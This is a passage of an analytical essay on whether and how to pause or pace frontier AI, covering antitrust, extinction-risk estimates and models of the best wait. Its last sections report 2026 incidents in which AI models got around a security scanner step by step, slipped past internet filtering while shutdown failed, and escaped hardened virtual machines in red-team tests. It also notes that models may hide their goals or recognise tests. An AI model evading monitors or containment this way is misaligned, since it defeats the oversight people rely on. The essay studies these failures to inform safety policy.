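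The lead can also change. Anthropic has argued that the United States and its allies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if they stopped distillation and the evasion of export controls on chips. That would be long enough for the year or two Amodei wants, with perhaps nothing to spare. They would also be working hard to hold China back while asking it to cooperate on safety.

In the United States, companies that want to slow down together face antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they offer. Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that public support for a slowdown from the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, 2026,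 *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*).

American courts generally let competitors jointly ask the government for regulation, so public support for a law seems a weak basis for the suit. A private understanding to hold back models would be more serious. Customers also have some reason to worry about a waiver, because companies allowed to agree on how fast to improve their products could use safety as an excuse to compete less. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

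A law that set the same limit for everyone would avoid most of this difficulty, since companies can obey a law without having to agree with their competitors. It would also stop one company from profiting when another slows down.

### How a pause could backfire

Bostrom's 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence distinguishes three kinds of pause. A leading developer can use up its lead on safety work, a government can impose a national moratorium, or states can agree on an international ban. Each could gain more time than the one before and needs the consent of more people.

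A leading developer can use its lead for safety work without anyone else's agreement, but it has to know how large the lead is. Suppose that its system carries a 30 percent risk and that safety work cuts the remaining risk by a twentieth each month. With a lead of eight months, it can wait until the end and launch at about 20 percent. Now suppose the lead is equally likely to be four months or eight, and that a rival who got there first would launch at 40 percent. Waiting eight months then gives an average risk of 30 percent, the same as launching at once, while waiting four months gives 24 percent. A cautious leader should therefore launch well before it expects its lead to run out, and in a close race it can hardly pause at all.

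Slowing down early could also use up the lead on systems from which researchers can learn little, leaving none for when it matters. Lifland and colleagues reply that slowing down early need not shrink the lead. American companies cannot yet keep a determined state from stealing their models. If they race to superhuman AI now, China might have it almost immediately afterwards, whereas a company that slows down and improves its security might end up further ahead. The argument works only if security improves in the meantime.

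The obvious objection to a national moratorium is that it would help China. Johnson and Bessent raised it, and Leavy (2026) put it in the headline *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. The reply is that the United States can resume development if China gets close, and gain about a year of safety work in the meantime. China might also slow down for its own sake. I think the reply is sound in principle, but it depends on American intelligence agencies noticing Chinese progress early enough, which would be difficult if the most advanced work were secret.

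A moratorium could also move the work from companies into secret military programmes, where outside evaluators would have no access. To prevent this, the government would have to put its own projects under the same limits and auditors. A government that fears losing to China may well refuse, so this objection is harder to answer than the one about China catching up.

An international ban removes that fear if it holds, and Lifland and colleagues think it could gain years or even decades. But it creates a danger when it ends. If the world's stock of AI chips doubled every year during a five-year ban, the first developer to break out would have 32 times as much computing power as before the ban, and the progress that people had meant to slow could come all at once. Lifland and colleagues call these idle chips "dry tinder". They propose "mutually assured compute destruction", so that neither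 side could benefit from its stockpile if the deal collapsed. States could also limit chip production during the ban and raise the permitted level of AI in small steps afterwards.

All three kinds of pause could come too early. If nothing visibly dangerous happened, people might conclude that the warnings were false and refuse to pause again. But a government that has never slowed AI down is unlikely to do it well in an emergency, and may still be debating whether the dangerous stage has arrived after AI has passed it. A modest limit now, such as reserving 5 to 20 percent of computing power for published safety research, would give auditors practice at little cost. This seems better than waiting for an ideal moment that nobody may recognise.

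### Too weak, or not sincere

Some of Amodei's sharpest critics want AI development to slow down much more than he does. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks very small, and he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, so it probably requires an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. He would resume research only if negotiations failed, and then as slowly as the race allowed.

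Larsen and Dean likewise expect that the year's delay they propose would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to spend the year setting up something more durable. But an insufficient measure can still be worth a great deal. In the AI Futures Project's own example, American pacing would cut the chance of a takeover from 75 to 40 percent, a larger gain than most policies could offer.

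Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to the strategy behind Amodei's essays, which is for Anthropic to lead the field so that its good practices spread to other companies. Amodei calls this a race to the top. Mowshowitz argues that it also draws those companies into a faster race to superintelligence, and that Anthropic's own standards are badly inadequate. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field. He also says that good practices spread to some extent even from a company that isn't in the lead, which weakens the case for leading.

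Other critics doubt that the companies are sincere about slowing down. When Anthropic raised the idea of a coordinated slowdown in June, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said he did not think the call was genuine, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Sacks suggested the companies were worried about liability for a damaging cyberattack. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that a commercial race is dangerous but points out that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to go public. Karpf also objects to letting the industry regulate itself.

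A slowdown that kept the companies in their current order would benefit the leader, and one that mainly restricted the leader would benefit the companies behind it, so neither Amodei's proposal nor his rivals' support is good evidence of sincerity. Sincerity matters less if outsiders can check what the companies do. Embedded evaluators and audited records of computing power would show whether a company had slowed down, and a company that was bluffing would have good reason to resist these checks.

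Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped popularise the term AGI, has doubted the value of slowing down at all. In 2023 he told the news agency AFP that the language models of the day did not justify a pause, because they could not do the many-step reasoning that science requires. Amodei agrees that a pause would have achieved little then. But Goertzel's reason no longer holds, because models now carry out research and plan attacks on computer networks.

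## How dangerous it is to wait

The danger of any plan to pause or pace AI depends on h, the yearly background risk in the survival formula. Estimates of h must exclude the chance that superintelligence itself kills everyone, because p already covers it. Toby Ord's much-quoted estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe within a century comes mostly from AI, so it is a weaker reason not to wait than it seems.

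### Natural extinction

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses how long humans have already lasted to put an upper bound on their natural extinction rate. Nobody can measure that rate directly, because humans have never gone extinct, and adding up known hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes would miss the unknown ones.

At a constant yearly risk of 1 in 87,000, a species has only a 1 in 10 chance of lasting 200,000 years, which is roughly the age of *Homo sapiens* on a cautious reading of the fossils. Higher rates make surviving that long even less likely. The upper bound on the risk therefore depends on which survival record one uses and how unlikely a record one is willing to accept.

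| Record of survival | Yearly risk that gives the record a 1 in 10 chance | Yearly risk that gives it a 1 in a million chance |
|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| *Homo sapiens*, 315,000 years | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Genus *Homo*, 2 million years | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

The familiar figure of 1 in 870,000 is the most optimistic in the table. It is based on the weaker standard of evidence and on the assumption that modern humans share one extinction rate with the whole genus, several of whose species died out. All the figures depend on the assumption that natural risks have stayed the same or fallen. The researcher Seth Baum has objected that modern civilisation may be fragile in ways that early humans were not, so an eruption they could survive might now destroy the systems that feed people.

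A deeper worry is that survivors will always find a record of survival, however dangerous their world was. If humans need a long time to develop the science for dating fossils, anyone who can estimate the risk from their record must already have survived that long. That part of the record is therefore no evidence of safety.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much this could distort the result. If science depends on a chance breakthrough that might come early or late, correcting for this distortion raises the bound by less than a factor of two. This is because, in a very dangerous world, the few humans who survived to do science would mostly have developed it unusually early. If humans typically died out after 1,000 years, those observers would see a history of about 1,000 years, not 200,000.

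The argument fails only if science must take nearly 200,000 years to develop. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible, because some African communities were making art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. Extinction rates for other species, whose survival was not necessary for humans to exist, also fit the cautious bounds. One of the higher estimates for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about a 1 in 560,000 chance per year for each species.

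Even if natural hazards had a 1 in 14,000 chance of causing extinction each year, they would add only about 0.07 percentage points to the risk over a ten-year delay. At 1 in 870,000, they would add about 0.001 percentage points.

### Nuclear war

The same method puts only a very weak limit on the extinction risk from nuclear weapons. People have lived with them for 81 years, which by the 1 in 10 standard rules out only a yearly risk above 2.8 percent.

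Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suspect that the actual risk of extinction is well above the natural rate. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and one in two. If one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, the risk that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times the most cautious bound on the natural rate.

There is little history to go on, so researchers have asked people to estimate the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the largest such exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. Clancy used its results in his model of science. The 89 superforecasters and 80 experts first made forecasts alone, then debated them within their own group, then joined mixed teams, and finally read what other teams had written. The organisers could not check forecasts about 2100 soon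 enough to motivate people by rewarding accuracy, so they rewarded participants for predicting one another's answers.

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in population below 5,000. The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. The expert forecasts in the first four rows come from specialists in each danger, and those in the last row come from all the experts.

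| Cause | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Catastrophe, experts | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.85% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| All causes | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |

The superforecasters' figures imply that about one nuclear catastrophe in 54 would end in extinction, while the nuclear experts' figures imply about one in 15. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?* suggests that the two groups disagreed less about the chance of war than about nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and crops fail for years.

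Climate modellers also disagree about the effects of nuclear war. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) reports that one team estimates a war between Russia and the United States could kill more than five billion people, while another expects much less soot and milder effects. Some forecasters distrusted the grimmer models because many of the researchers had campaigned for arms control, though the researchers may have campaigned because of their findings. Even five billion deaths would leave about three billion people alive. Forecasters pointed out that a war would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere and that nobody would have much reason to attack isolated Pacific islands.

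In a newer survey, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least ten million people before 2045. The median estimate was 5 percent among experts and 1 percent among superforecasters. Ten million people are about 0.12 percent of humanity, so these figures don't belong in h.

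The survey's one useful finding about waiting is that experts think people could make it safer. They estimated that six policies, including a secure communications network for the leaders of nuclear states and reviews of how a weapon might go off by mistake, would together halve the risk. They gave each of the two most popular policies only a 15 percent chance of adoption.

### Pathogens and climate change

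Estimates of extinction from engineered pathogens differ even more. The experts' median in the tournament was a hundred times the superforecasters', and Ord's estimate of 3.3 percent over a century is more than three times the experts'. But Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, reports that only seven biological experts answered the final survey. The organisers also kept the question out of the main tournament to avoid spreading dangerous ideas, so nobody had to defend an answer in writing. During the tournament, the superforecasters cut their estimate about tenfold, while the experts raised theirs slightly.

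The case for a low figure is that a pathogen would have to reach nearly everyone, including people in remote places, and kill or sterilise nearly all of them. Many forecasters also doubted that a state would want a weapon it couldn't aim. But a few groups have wanted mass death for its own sake. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, for example, tried to make an anthrax weapon and carried out nerve agent attacks.

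In 2024 a group of biologists called for a halt to work on "mirror bacteria", whose molecules would be mirror images of those in all existing life. They argued that such bacteria might spread almost everywhere, because they could evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants and have few natural predators. Some of the usual objections don't apply to such a disaster, because it could harm crops and ecosystems as well as people. Nobody can reliably estimate its probability.

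Climate change adds little to the extinction risk of a short delay. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report that Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill both judge the direct risk very low, though other researchers complain that scientists have neglected the worst cases. In one model, very high carbon dioxide levels break up a type of low cloud and add 8°C of warming. The researchers who built the model stress how uncertain it is, and carbon dioxide would take a long time to reach those levels.

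In October 2026 a commission of the medical journal *The Lancet* listed 17 threats to health. *Human extinction 'now possible' doctors warn* (Cribb, 2026) reports that the commission concluded nuclear war and malicious use of AI could wipe out humanity before 2100, while climate breakdown might do so in later centuries. Headlines such as *Malicious use of AI may end humanity by 2100, study says* (Euronews, 2026) made this sound like a forecast, but *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (Common Dreams, 2026) describes the likelihood of both dangers as low.

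### From forecasts to a yearly rate

Comparing these estimates with the harm from a delay requires spreading them over the years they cover. The table shows the results for nuclear war and pathogens combined, and for all causes except AI.

| Estimate | Nuclear war and pathogens, per year | All causes except AI, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.001% | 0.008% |
| Experts, 2022 | 0.02% | 0.04% |
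| Ord, 2020 | 0.035% | 0.08% |

The second column is higher partly because it includes dangers that nobody has named. But forecasters in the tournament estimated total extinction risk separately, and their answers to separate questions need not add up. Ord's figures also include existential catastrophes short of extinction. A 2008 survey of specialists by Sandberg and Bostrom put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 19 percent, including 5 percent from AI. Excluding AI, that is about 0.17 percent a year, the highest of these estimates.

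A constant rate leaves out changes in the risk over time. The tournament's experts put the chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1 percent of humanity at 1.22 percent by 2030, 8 percent by 2050 and 10.25 percent by 2100. That works out at about 0.15 percent a year until 2030, 0.36 percent between 2030 and 2050, and 0.05 percent afterwards. The superforecasters' annual risk also peaks between 2030 and 2050, though only slightly. These forecasts fit the idea of a time of perils, and they imply that a delay in the 2030s would be more dangerous than the average rate suggests.

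### How far to trust the forecasters

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. If argument had brought them together, their shared answer would deserve some confidence. The researchers suspect that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, which is easier when nobody can prove a forecast wrong for decades.

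We also can't yet tell from the record which group to believe. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and that a person's accuracy on these questions was not correlated with their view of long-term risk. Both groups underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did so, and the experts had given it 8.6 percent.

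Estimates of small probabilities can also depend heavily on the format of the question. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* noted that, in a survey of the public, people gave extinction estimates about a million times lower when the question used odds instead of percentages. An employee of the institute thought the effect would be weaker among experts and superforecasters, but nobody had tested this in the tournament.

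The experts were not a random sample either. About 42 percent of them had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Extinction risk is a common concern in that movement, which could push the experts' estimates up. It seems reasonable to use the forecasts as rough evidence that the non-AI risk is well below 1 percent a year, but not to choose between 0.01 and 0.05 percent.

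### The Great Filter

Forecasters can only estimate dangers they can imagine. *Superintelligence 27*, Katja Grace's reading-group summary, reports an argument from Kenzi Amodei that the unimagined ones may be worse. Astronomers can detect about 10²² stars, yet nobody has seen a civilisation spreading among them. So at least one step between the formation of a star and the settlement of much of space, known as the Great Filter, must be extremely hard. If it was an early step, such as the origin of life, humanity has already passed it, but if it lies ahead, humanity will probably fail as everyone else has.

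An AI that destroyed its makers and took over the galaxy would be as visible as the civilisation it replaced. We see no such AI, so it is probably not what stops civilisations. If a filter that stops civilisations lies in our future, it more likely acts before superintelligence. Bostrom would then be wrong to think the present world's risks are low compared with those of AI.

But an empty sky is equally likely whether the filter is behind humanity or ahead of it. The conclusion that it is probably ahead depends on a disputed rule for reasoning from one's own existence, which favours theories in proportion to how many observers like us they predict. Suppose that on one theory a single civilisation gets as far as ours, and on another a million do and then perish. The rule multiplies the odds of the second theory by a million. Someone who first gave that theory a 1 in 1,000 chance would end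 up 99.9 percent sure of it, while someone who rejects the rule would still give it 1 in 1,000.

Readers of the summary found other gaps. One noted that an AI might kill its makers and never leave its planet, so the filter could still be AI. Another doubted that known dangers are deadly enough to stop nearly every civilisation, and saw this as a reason to think the filter is in the past. A third wanted to race to build self-replicating space robots, because a civilisation that launched them would by definition have got past the filter. The robots might leave something of humanity behind, but they wouldn't make anyone on Earth safer.

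The argument is a fair reason to assign some probability to unknown dangers before AI, but it doesn't give a yearly rate. It is also a poor argument for haste, because if almost every civilisation has failed, the hasty ones presumably failed too.

### Waiting with powerful AI

The 2022 forecasts cover a long period, and most of the forecasters did not expect AI to advance as fast as it has. A pause now would keep AI at a stage where it can already help attackers as well as defenders. Clancy cites a 2014 book in which Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that the main obstacle to biological weapons has been the difficulty of the research, not access to materials. AI could supply some of the skill that attackers lack.

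The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs* describes a later survey of 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 superforecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI could meet certain benchmarks, such as matching a team of experts at solving practical problems in virology.

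An epidemic of that size would kill about one person in 83,000, so the forecast is little direct evidence about extinction. But if the extinction risk from pathogens also rose fivefold, the tournament experts' figures would put the yearly extinction risk from nuclear war and pathogens at about 0.07 percent, up from 0.02. The risk over a ten-year wait would then be 0.7 percent instead of 0.2.

Whether the danger keeps growing during a pause depends on who pauses. If only the leading companies stop, models that anyone can download will catch up with theirs, and more people will be able to misuse the most dangerous abilities. If everyone stops, access to existing abilities will still spread for a while, but the abilities will not grow. Governments can use the time to screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and improve vaccines. The yearly risk could then rise at first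 and fall later.

Stopping before AI has these abilities would avoid the extra risk for as long as the pause lasted. Getting close to superintelligence quickly and waiting there would mean accepting that risk. A late pause may still be worthwhile, but someone who recommends it should use a higher h than the forecasts from 2022 suggest.

### The price of ten years

A ten-year delay carries a background extinction risk of 1 − exp(−10h). The last two columns show how far the step risk would have to fall to offset this if it were 10 or 50 percent today.

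| Yearly background risk | Extinction risk over ten years | Step risk must fall from 10% to below | Step risk must fall from 50% to below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 9.9% | 49.95% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9.1% | 49.5% |
| 1% | 9.5% | 0.5% | 44.7% |

All the estimates of non-AI extinction risk are far below the 1 percent a year in the bottom row. AI or some unknown danger would have to multiply the tournament experts' estimate of 0.04 percent a year by 25 to reach that level. Someone could more easily arrive at 1 percent by mistaking a forecast of events that kill millions for a forecast of extinction.

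At a risk of 0.04 percent a year, waiting ten years carries a total risk of about 0.4 percent. Someone who thinks a transition today would carry a 10 percent risk should accept the delay if it brings that risk below about 9.6 percent.

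## How much safety extra time buys

Delaying the transition exposes humanity to background risk. The benefit of the delay depends on how quickly safety work lowers p, the risk from the transition itself. A ten-year delay is worth far more if p falls by a tenth each year than if it hardly changes.

### The best time to stop waiting

Damon Binder worked out the simplest rule in 2021, in a model that Bostrom cites as a minimalist forerunner of his own. The only goal in Binder's model is that humanity survives. People can launch superintelligence whenever they like, and a successful launch ends all other danger. If they launch after t years, the chance of survival is

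S(t) = exp(−ht) × (1 − p₀ × exp(−rt))

where h is the yearly background risk, p₀ is the step risk today and r is the rate at which safety work reduces it.

Suppose the step risk has fallen to p, and people consider waiting one more year. Safety work in that year removes about r × p of the risk. The wait costs about h × (1 − p), since a background catastrophe makes a difference only if the launch would have succeeded. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the gain exceeds the cost, and the two are equal when

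r × p = h × (1 − p), or p = h/(h + r)

Suppose the step risk is 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, so that r is 0.105. If h is 0.1 percent, people should wait until the step risk is down to 0.94 percent, which takes about 29 years. The first year of waiting removes two percentage points of step risk and adds less than a tenth of a point of risk from the wait itself. By year 29, another year of waiting would remove only as much risk as it adds. If h is 1 percent, people should wait until the step risk is down to 8.7 percent, which takes about 8 years.

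When h is 0.1 percent, the full wait raises the chance of survival from 80 to 96.2 percent. The chance reaches 92.1 percent after ten years and 95.6 percent after twenty, so most of the improvement comes early and stopping a decade too soon would do little harm.

With the same 20 percent risk falling at the same rate, Bostrom's formula for people now alive gives a wait of eight months. It has nearly the same form as Binder's, but uses the death rate of individuals instead of humanity's extinction rate. Bostrom sets that death rate at 2.5 percent a year, 25 times a background extinction risk of 0.1 percent, so the wait ends when the risk from launching falls to 18.6 percent instead of 0.94 percent. Someone who dies during the wait gets nothing from a safer launch, whereas humanity survives that person's death and still benefits.

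The table shows the best wait for an initial risk of 20 percent.

| What the launch date should maximise | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's survival, h = 0.04% | 165 years | 38 years | 8.4 years |
| Humanity's survival, h = 0.1% | 79 years | 29 years | 7.1 years |
| Humanity's survival, h = 1% | none | 7.9 years | 3.8 years |
| Life expectancy of people now alive | none | 8 months | 2.6 years |

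Part of the gap comes from Bostrom's death rate, which is about three times too high. At the real rate of 0.75 percent, the eight months become about 11 years. The rest of the gap is largest when safety research is slow. If the risk falls by only 1 percent a year, someone who cares about people now alive should launch at once, while someone who cares about humanity should usually wait for generations. If the risk halves every year, their best launch dates are only a few years apart.

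They also need different amounts of evidence. With a step risk of 20 percent and h at 0.1 percent, waiting improves humanity's chances if safety work removes more than about 0.4 percent of the risk each year. For waiting to benefit people now alive, using Bostrom's death rate, it must remove more than about 9 percent a year. So the case for some delay on behalf of future generations holds even if safety research removes very little of the risk each year, provided someone can impose the delay.

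In this model, a government may also launch too early. A government that feared nuclear attack might put the risk of its own destruction at 1 percent a year. By Binder's rule, it would launch once the step risk fell to 8.7 percent, although humanity would do better to wait until it fell to 0.94 percent. A safety method that everyone can use might therefore make a launch acceptable to the most frightened government long before it is acceptable to anyone else.

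The assumption that risk keeps falling by the same percentage each year is optimistic. Suppose that 5 of the initial 20 percentage points come from a problem that nobody can solve, and the other 15 fall by a tenth each year. With h at 0.1 percent, the best wait shortens only from 29 years to 27, but the risk at launch rises from 0.94 percent to 5.9 percent.

### A risk ceiling and a deadline

In Binder's model, safety improves simply because time passes. A real company has to improve safety with chips and researchers that it could use for other work. Gan includes this tradeoff in a model of a laboratory that divides a growing supply of computing power among serving customers, research on stronger AI, and safety research.

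A regulator promises that this laboratory's monthly risk of catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control over AI, will not exceed a set limit. It also promises that no level of capability will arrive more than a year later than it would have at full speed. The year represents the time a foreign rival would need to catch up. The regulator has to commit before knowing how productive safety research is, so both promises must hold at the lowest productivity it cannot rule out.

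Gan's numerical scenario begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top experts at nearly everything. At full speed, the transition takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent risk. The laboratory uses half its computing power for capability research, 5 percent for safety and the rest for customers, and its total computing power doubles every six months. The ceiling is about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies.

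In the model, safety knowledge reduces all later dangers by the same proportion. Without any safety knowledge, merely operating the final system would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, equivalent to a 94 percent chance of catastrophe within a month. This hazard is about 57 times the combined ceiling for the three companies, so safety research has to halve it nearly six times to reach the ceiling. If all computing power goes to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months and reaching the ceiling takes 17.2 months.

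The regulator has 30 months: 18 for development at full speed and 12 of permitted delay. If safety research were less than 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumes, even 30 months spent only on safety research would not be enough, and the regulator could not keep both promises under any rule. In practice, productivity would have to be higher than 0.57 times Gan's assumption, because the laboratory also has to develop the AI in that time.

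Under Gan's solution, called "learn-then-replay", the laboratory puts all its computing power into safety research for the first year, so capability does not advance. It then follows its original development path exactly a year late. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so the capability research that would have taken half of the total at full speed now takes an eighth. The other seven-eighths go to safety for the remaining 18 months.

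This policy keeps both promises if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as Gan assumes. At that minimum, it leaves an 8 percent risk of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent in the full-speed scenario. If Gan's productivity figure is right, the remaining risk is 2 percent.

A risk that stayed exactly at the ceiling for 30 months would add up to about 77 percent, so the ceiling alone does not guarantee the policy's much lower total. The policy achieves that total by keeping the risk far below the ceiling for most of that time.

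Customers get nothing until month 30, so they lose everything they would have received in the first two years. They lose only 13 percent of the value over five years, because at full speed five years of service would be worth nearly 14 times as much as two. If the regulator could rule out any productivity below Gan's figure, a version with smaller losses would be enough. The laboratory would learn for 7.5 months and keep serving customers afterwards. Customers would lose 4.1 percent of the five-year value and about half of the two-year value, and the remaining risk would be 8 percent.

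These estimates look too low to me. The model assumes that computing power keeps doubling under every rule, but a company with nothing to sell for two and a half years would struggle to pay for the chips. If its computing power grew more slowly, it would have less to spare for safety during the replay.

### Which numbers are judgments

Gan takes five inputs from the AI Futures Project:

- the 18 months that development takes at full speed
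- the 75 percent risk at that speed
- the 40 percent risk that would remain under good regulation
- the number of leading companies, which is three
- the year of delay that the lead over a rival allows.

These inputs are forecasts or informed guesses, except for the number of companies. Gan chose other inputs for illustration, including how the laboratory divides its computing power and the assumption that half the danger comes from running AI systems and half from advancing to stronger ones.

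The productivity of safety research is the most important number, and nobody has measured it. Gan represents good regulation as a one-year pause at the start, then calculates how productive safety research must be for that pause to cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent. A month of research, with the usual 5 percent of computing power, would have to remove 8.3 percent of all later danger. This figure is calculated from the AI Futures Project's guess, so it can't be evidence for that guess.

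At 8.3 percent a month, research removes about 64 percent of the danger in a year. Even at the minimum productivity that learn-then-replay requires, research at its usual scale must halve the danger every year. Someone who thinks a reduction of 10 percent a year is realistic is assuming about a tenth of Gan's productivity, and by Gan's calculation should conclude that no regulator can keep both promises.

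Gan also ran the scenario with full-speed risks of 25, 10 and 5 percent. The required productivity stayed the same because Gan lowered the ceiling in proportion to the risk. If a regulator kept the original ceiling in a less dangerous world, safety research would not need to be as productive.

If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down can increase the risk, because people are exposed to each dangerous system for longer. In the scenario, limiting capability research to 7.7 percent of computing power would then raise the risk by 5.4 percentage points. Requiring companies to do their research with older models would raise it by 16.8 points, because that rule adds most of its delay near the end, when the systems are most dangerous.

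### Early or late

Bostrom and Amodei both expect a month of safety work to achieve more when researchers can study systems close to the ones they fear. Gan's calculations support a late pause only under certain conditions. If research is equally productive throughout and its results still apply to stronger systems, a year-long pause should start immediately, because knowledge gained early protects people during everything that follows. That pause cuts the risk from 75 to 15 percent. At full speed, three-quarters of the danger falls in the last three months, so a pause that begins then may come after much of the harm has happened, and people have to spend it with a very dangerous system.

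Starting the pause immediately remains best even if research becomes three times as productive by the end. The best starting time changes clearly only if half of what researchers learn early also stops applying later. The pause should then begin after about nine months, but waiting lowers the remaining risk only from 30 to 27 percent.

Bostrom expects a larger change than this once AGI exists, and a large enough jump in safety progress would favour a later pause. His and Gan's positions are also closer than they seem, because Gan's earliest possible start for a pause is the day AI fully automates software engineering, which is already later than the pause people proposed in 2023.

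### What OpenAI's pauses changed

OpenAI halted parts of its work several times in 2026, and these pauses give some idea of what a company does with extra time. In July, OpenAI described a model that had got around a security scanner through a series of steps, each of which could look acceptable by itself. The company stopped using the model internally, rebuilt its monitoring to examine whole sequences of actions, and turned the incidents into new tests.

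A larger pause followed the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reports a two-week halt to reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it tested smaller ones.

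OpenAI said it had concentrated its monitoring on internal use of its best models and on its leading training runs, and had not covered every run in which a model could use tools. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. Staff who receive an alert are supposed to stop the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI also isolated risky work more thoroughly from the internet. It estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

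The monitoring relies partly on a model's written reasoning, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that this reasoning does not always reveal a model's real goals. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company knew this and had designed its training to make models less likely to hide their intentions.

Those two weeks did not fix the containment. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that on 20 September a research model found a gap in the filtering meant to keep it off the internet, and that the shutdown mechanism failed. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

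OpenAI also had its strongest models attack the new defences. According to *Securing our frontier model training environment*, the models escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new routes to the internet, and communicated between tasks that were meant to be isolated. It is much better to discover such holes in a test, but engineers who had just spent weeks on containment had still left holes that an AI could find.

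These episodes support the view that time close to dangerous systems is productive. OpenAI learned within weeks, from models capable of breaking its controls, where those controls were weak. But most of the improvements help detect or contain a misbehaving model, and they don't show that the next model will be less prone to misbehave. They were also some of the easiest improvements available, such as monitoring work that nobody had been monitoring, so a second year of pausing would probably achieve less per week than the first fortnight did.

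### Trying to measure the rate

None of this gives a value for r, because nobody knows how much these changes reduced the risk of catastrophe. Researchers can measure how often models misbehave in tests, but a model that scores better is not necessarily safer.

In an encouraging result on misuse, the share of forbidden cyber requests that the model failed to refuse in OpenAI's tests fell from 41 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5 percent with Astra. But Astra is also much better at hacking, so each remaining failure can do more damage. A model that refuses forbidden requests may also still pursue aims of its own.

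Greater ability can also make a model harder to control. OpenAI drew that lesson from the scanner incident in July, when a model that was good at long tasks learned what the approval system missed and got around it. The step risk might therefore rise with a new generation of models even while safety methods improve. Binder's example instead assumes that it falls by a tenth each year.

To turn such results into r, researchers would need to know how test failures relate to catastrophe. A system that misbehaves half as often in tests is half as dangerous only if the tests catch the failures that matter, and a system that can recognise a test might pass it by hiding its aims. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that companies have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats complete safety cases, the evidence-based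 arguments used in aviation and nuclear power, as something to work towards. OpenAI therefore doesn't claim to have evidence that would let a regulator put a lower bound on the productivity of safety research.

That leaves a wide range of possible rates. The rapid repairs at OpenAI suggest that a first short pause near dangerous capabilities would lower p quickly, but they provide almost no evidence about whether p would keep falling through the 29 years of Binder's example.

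### Chips that accumulate during a pause

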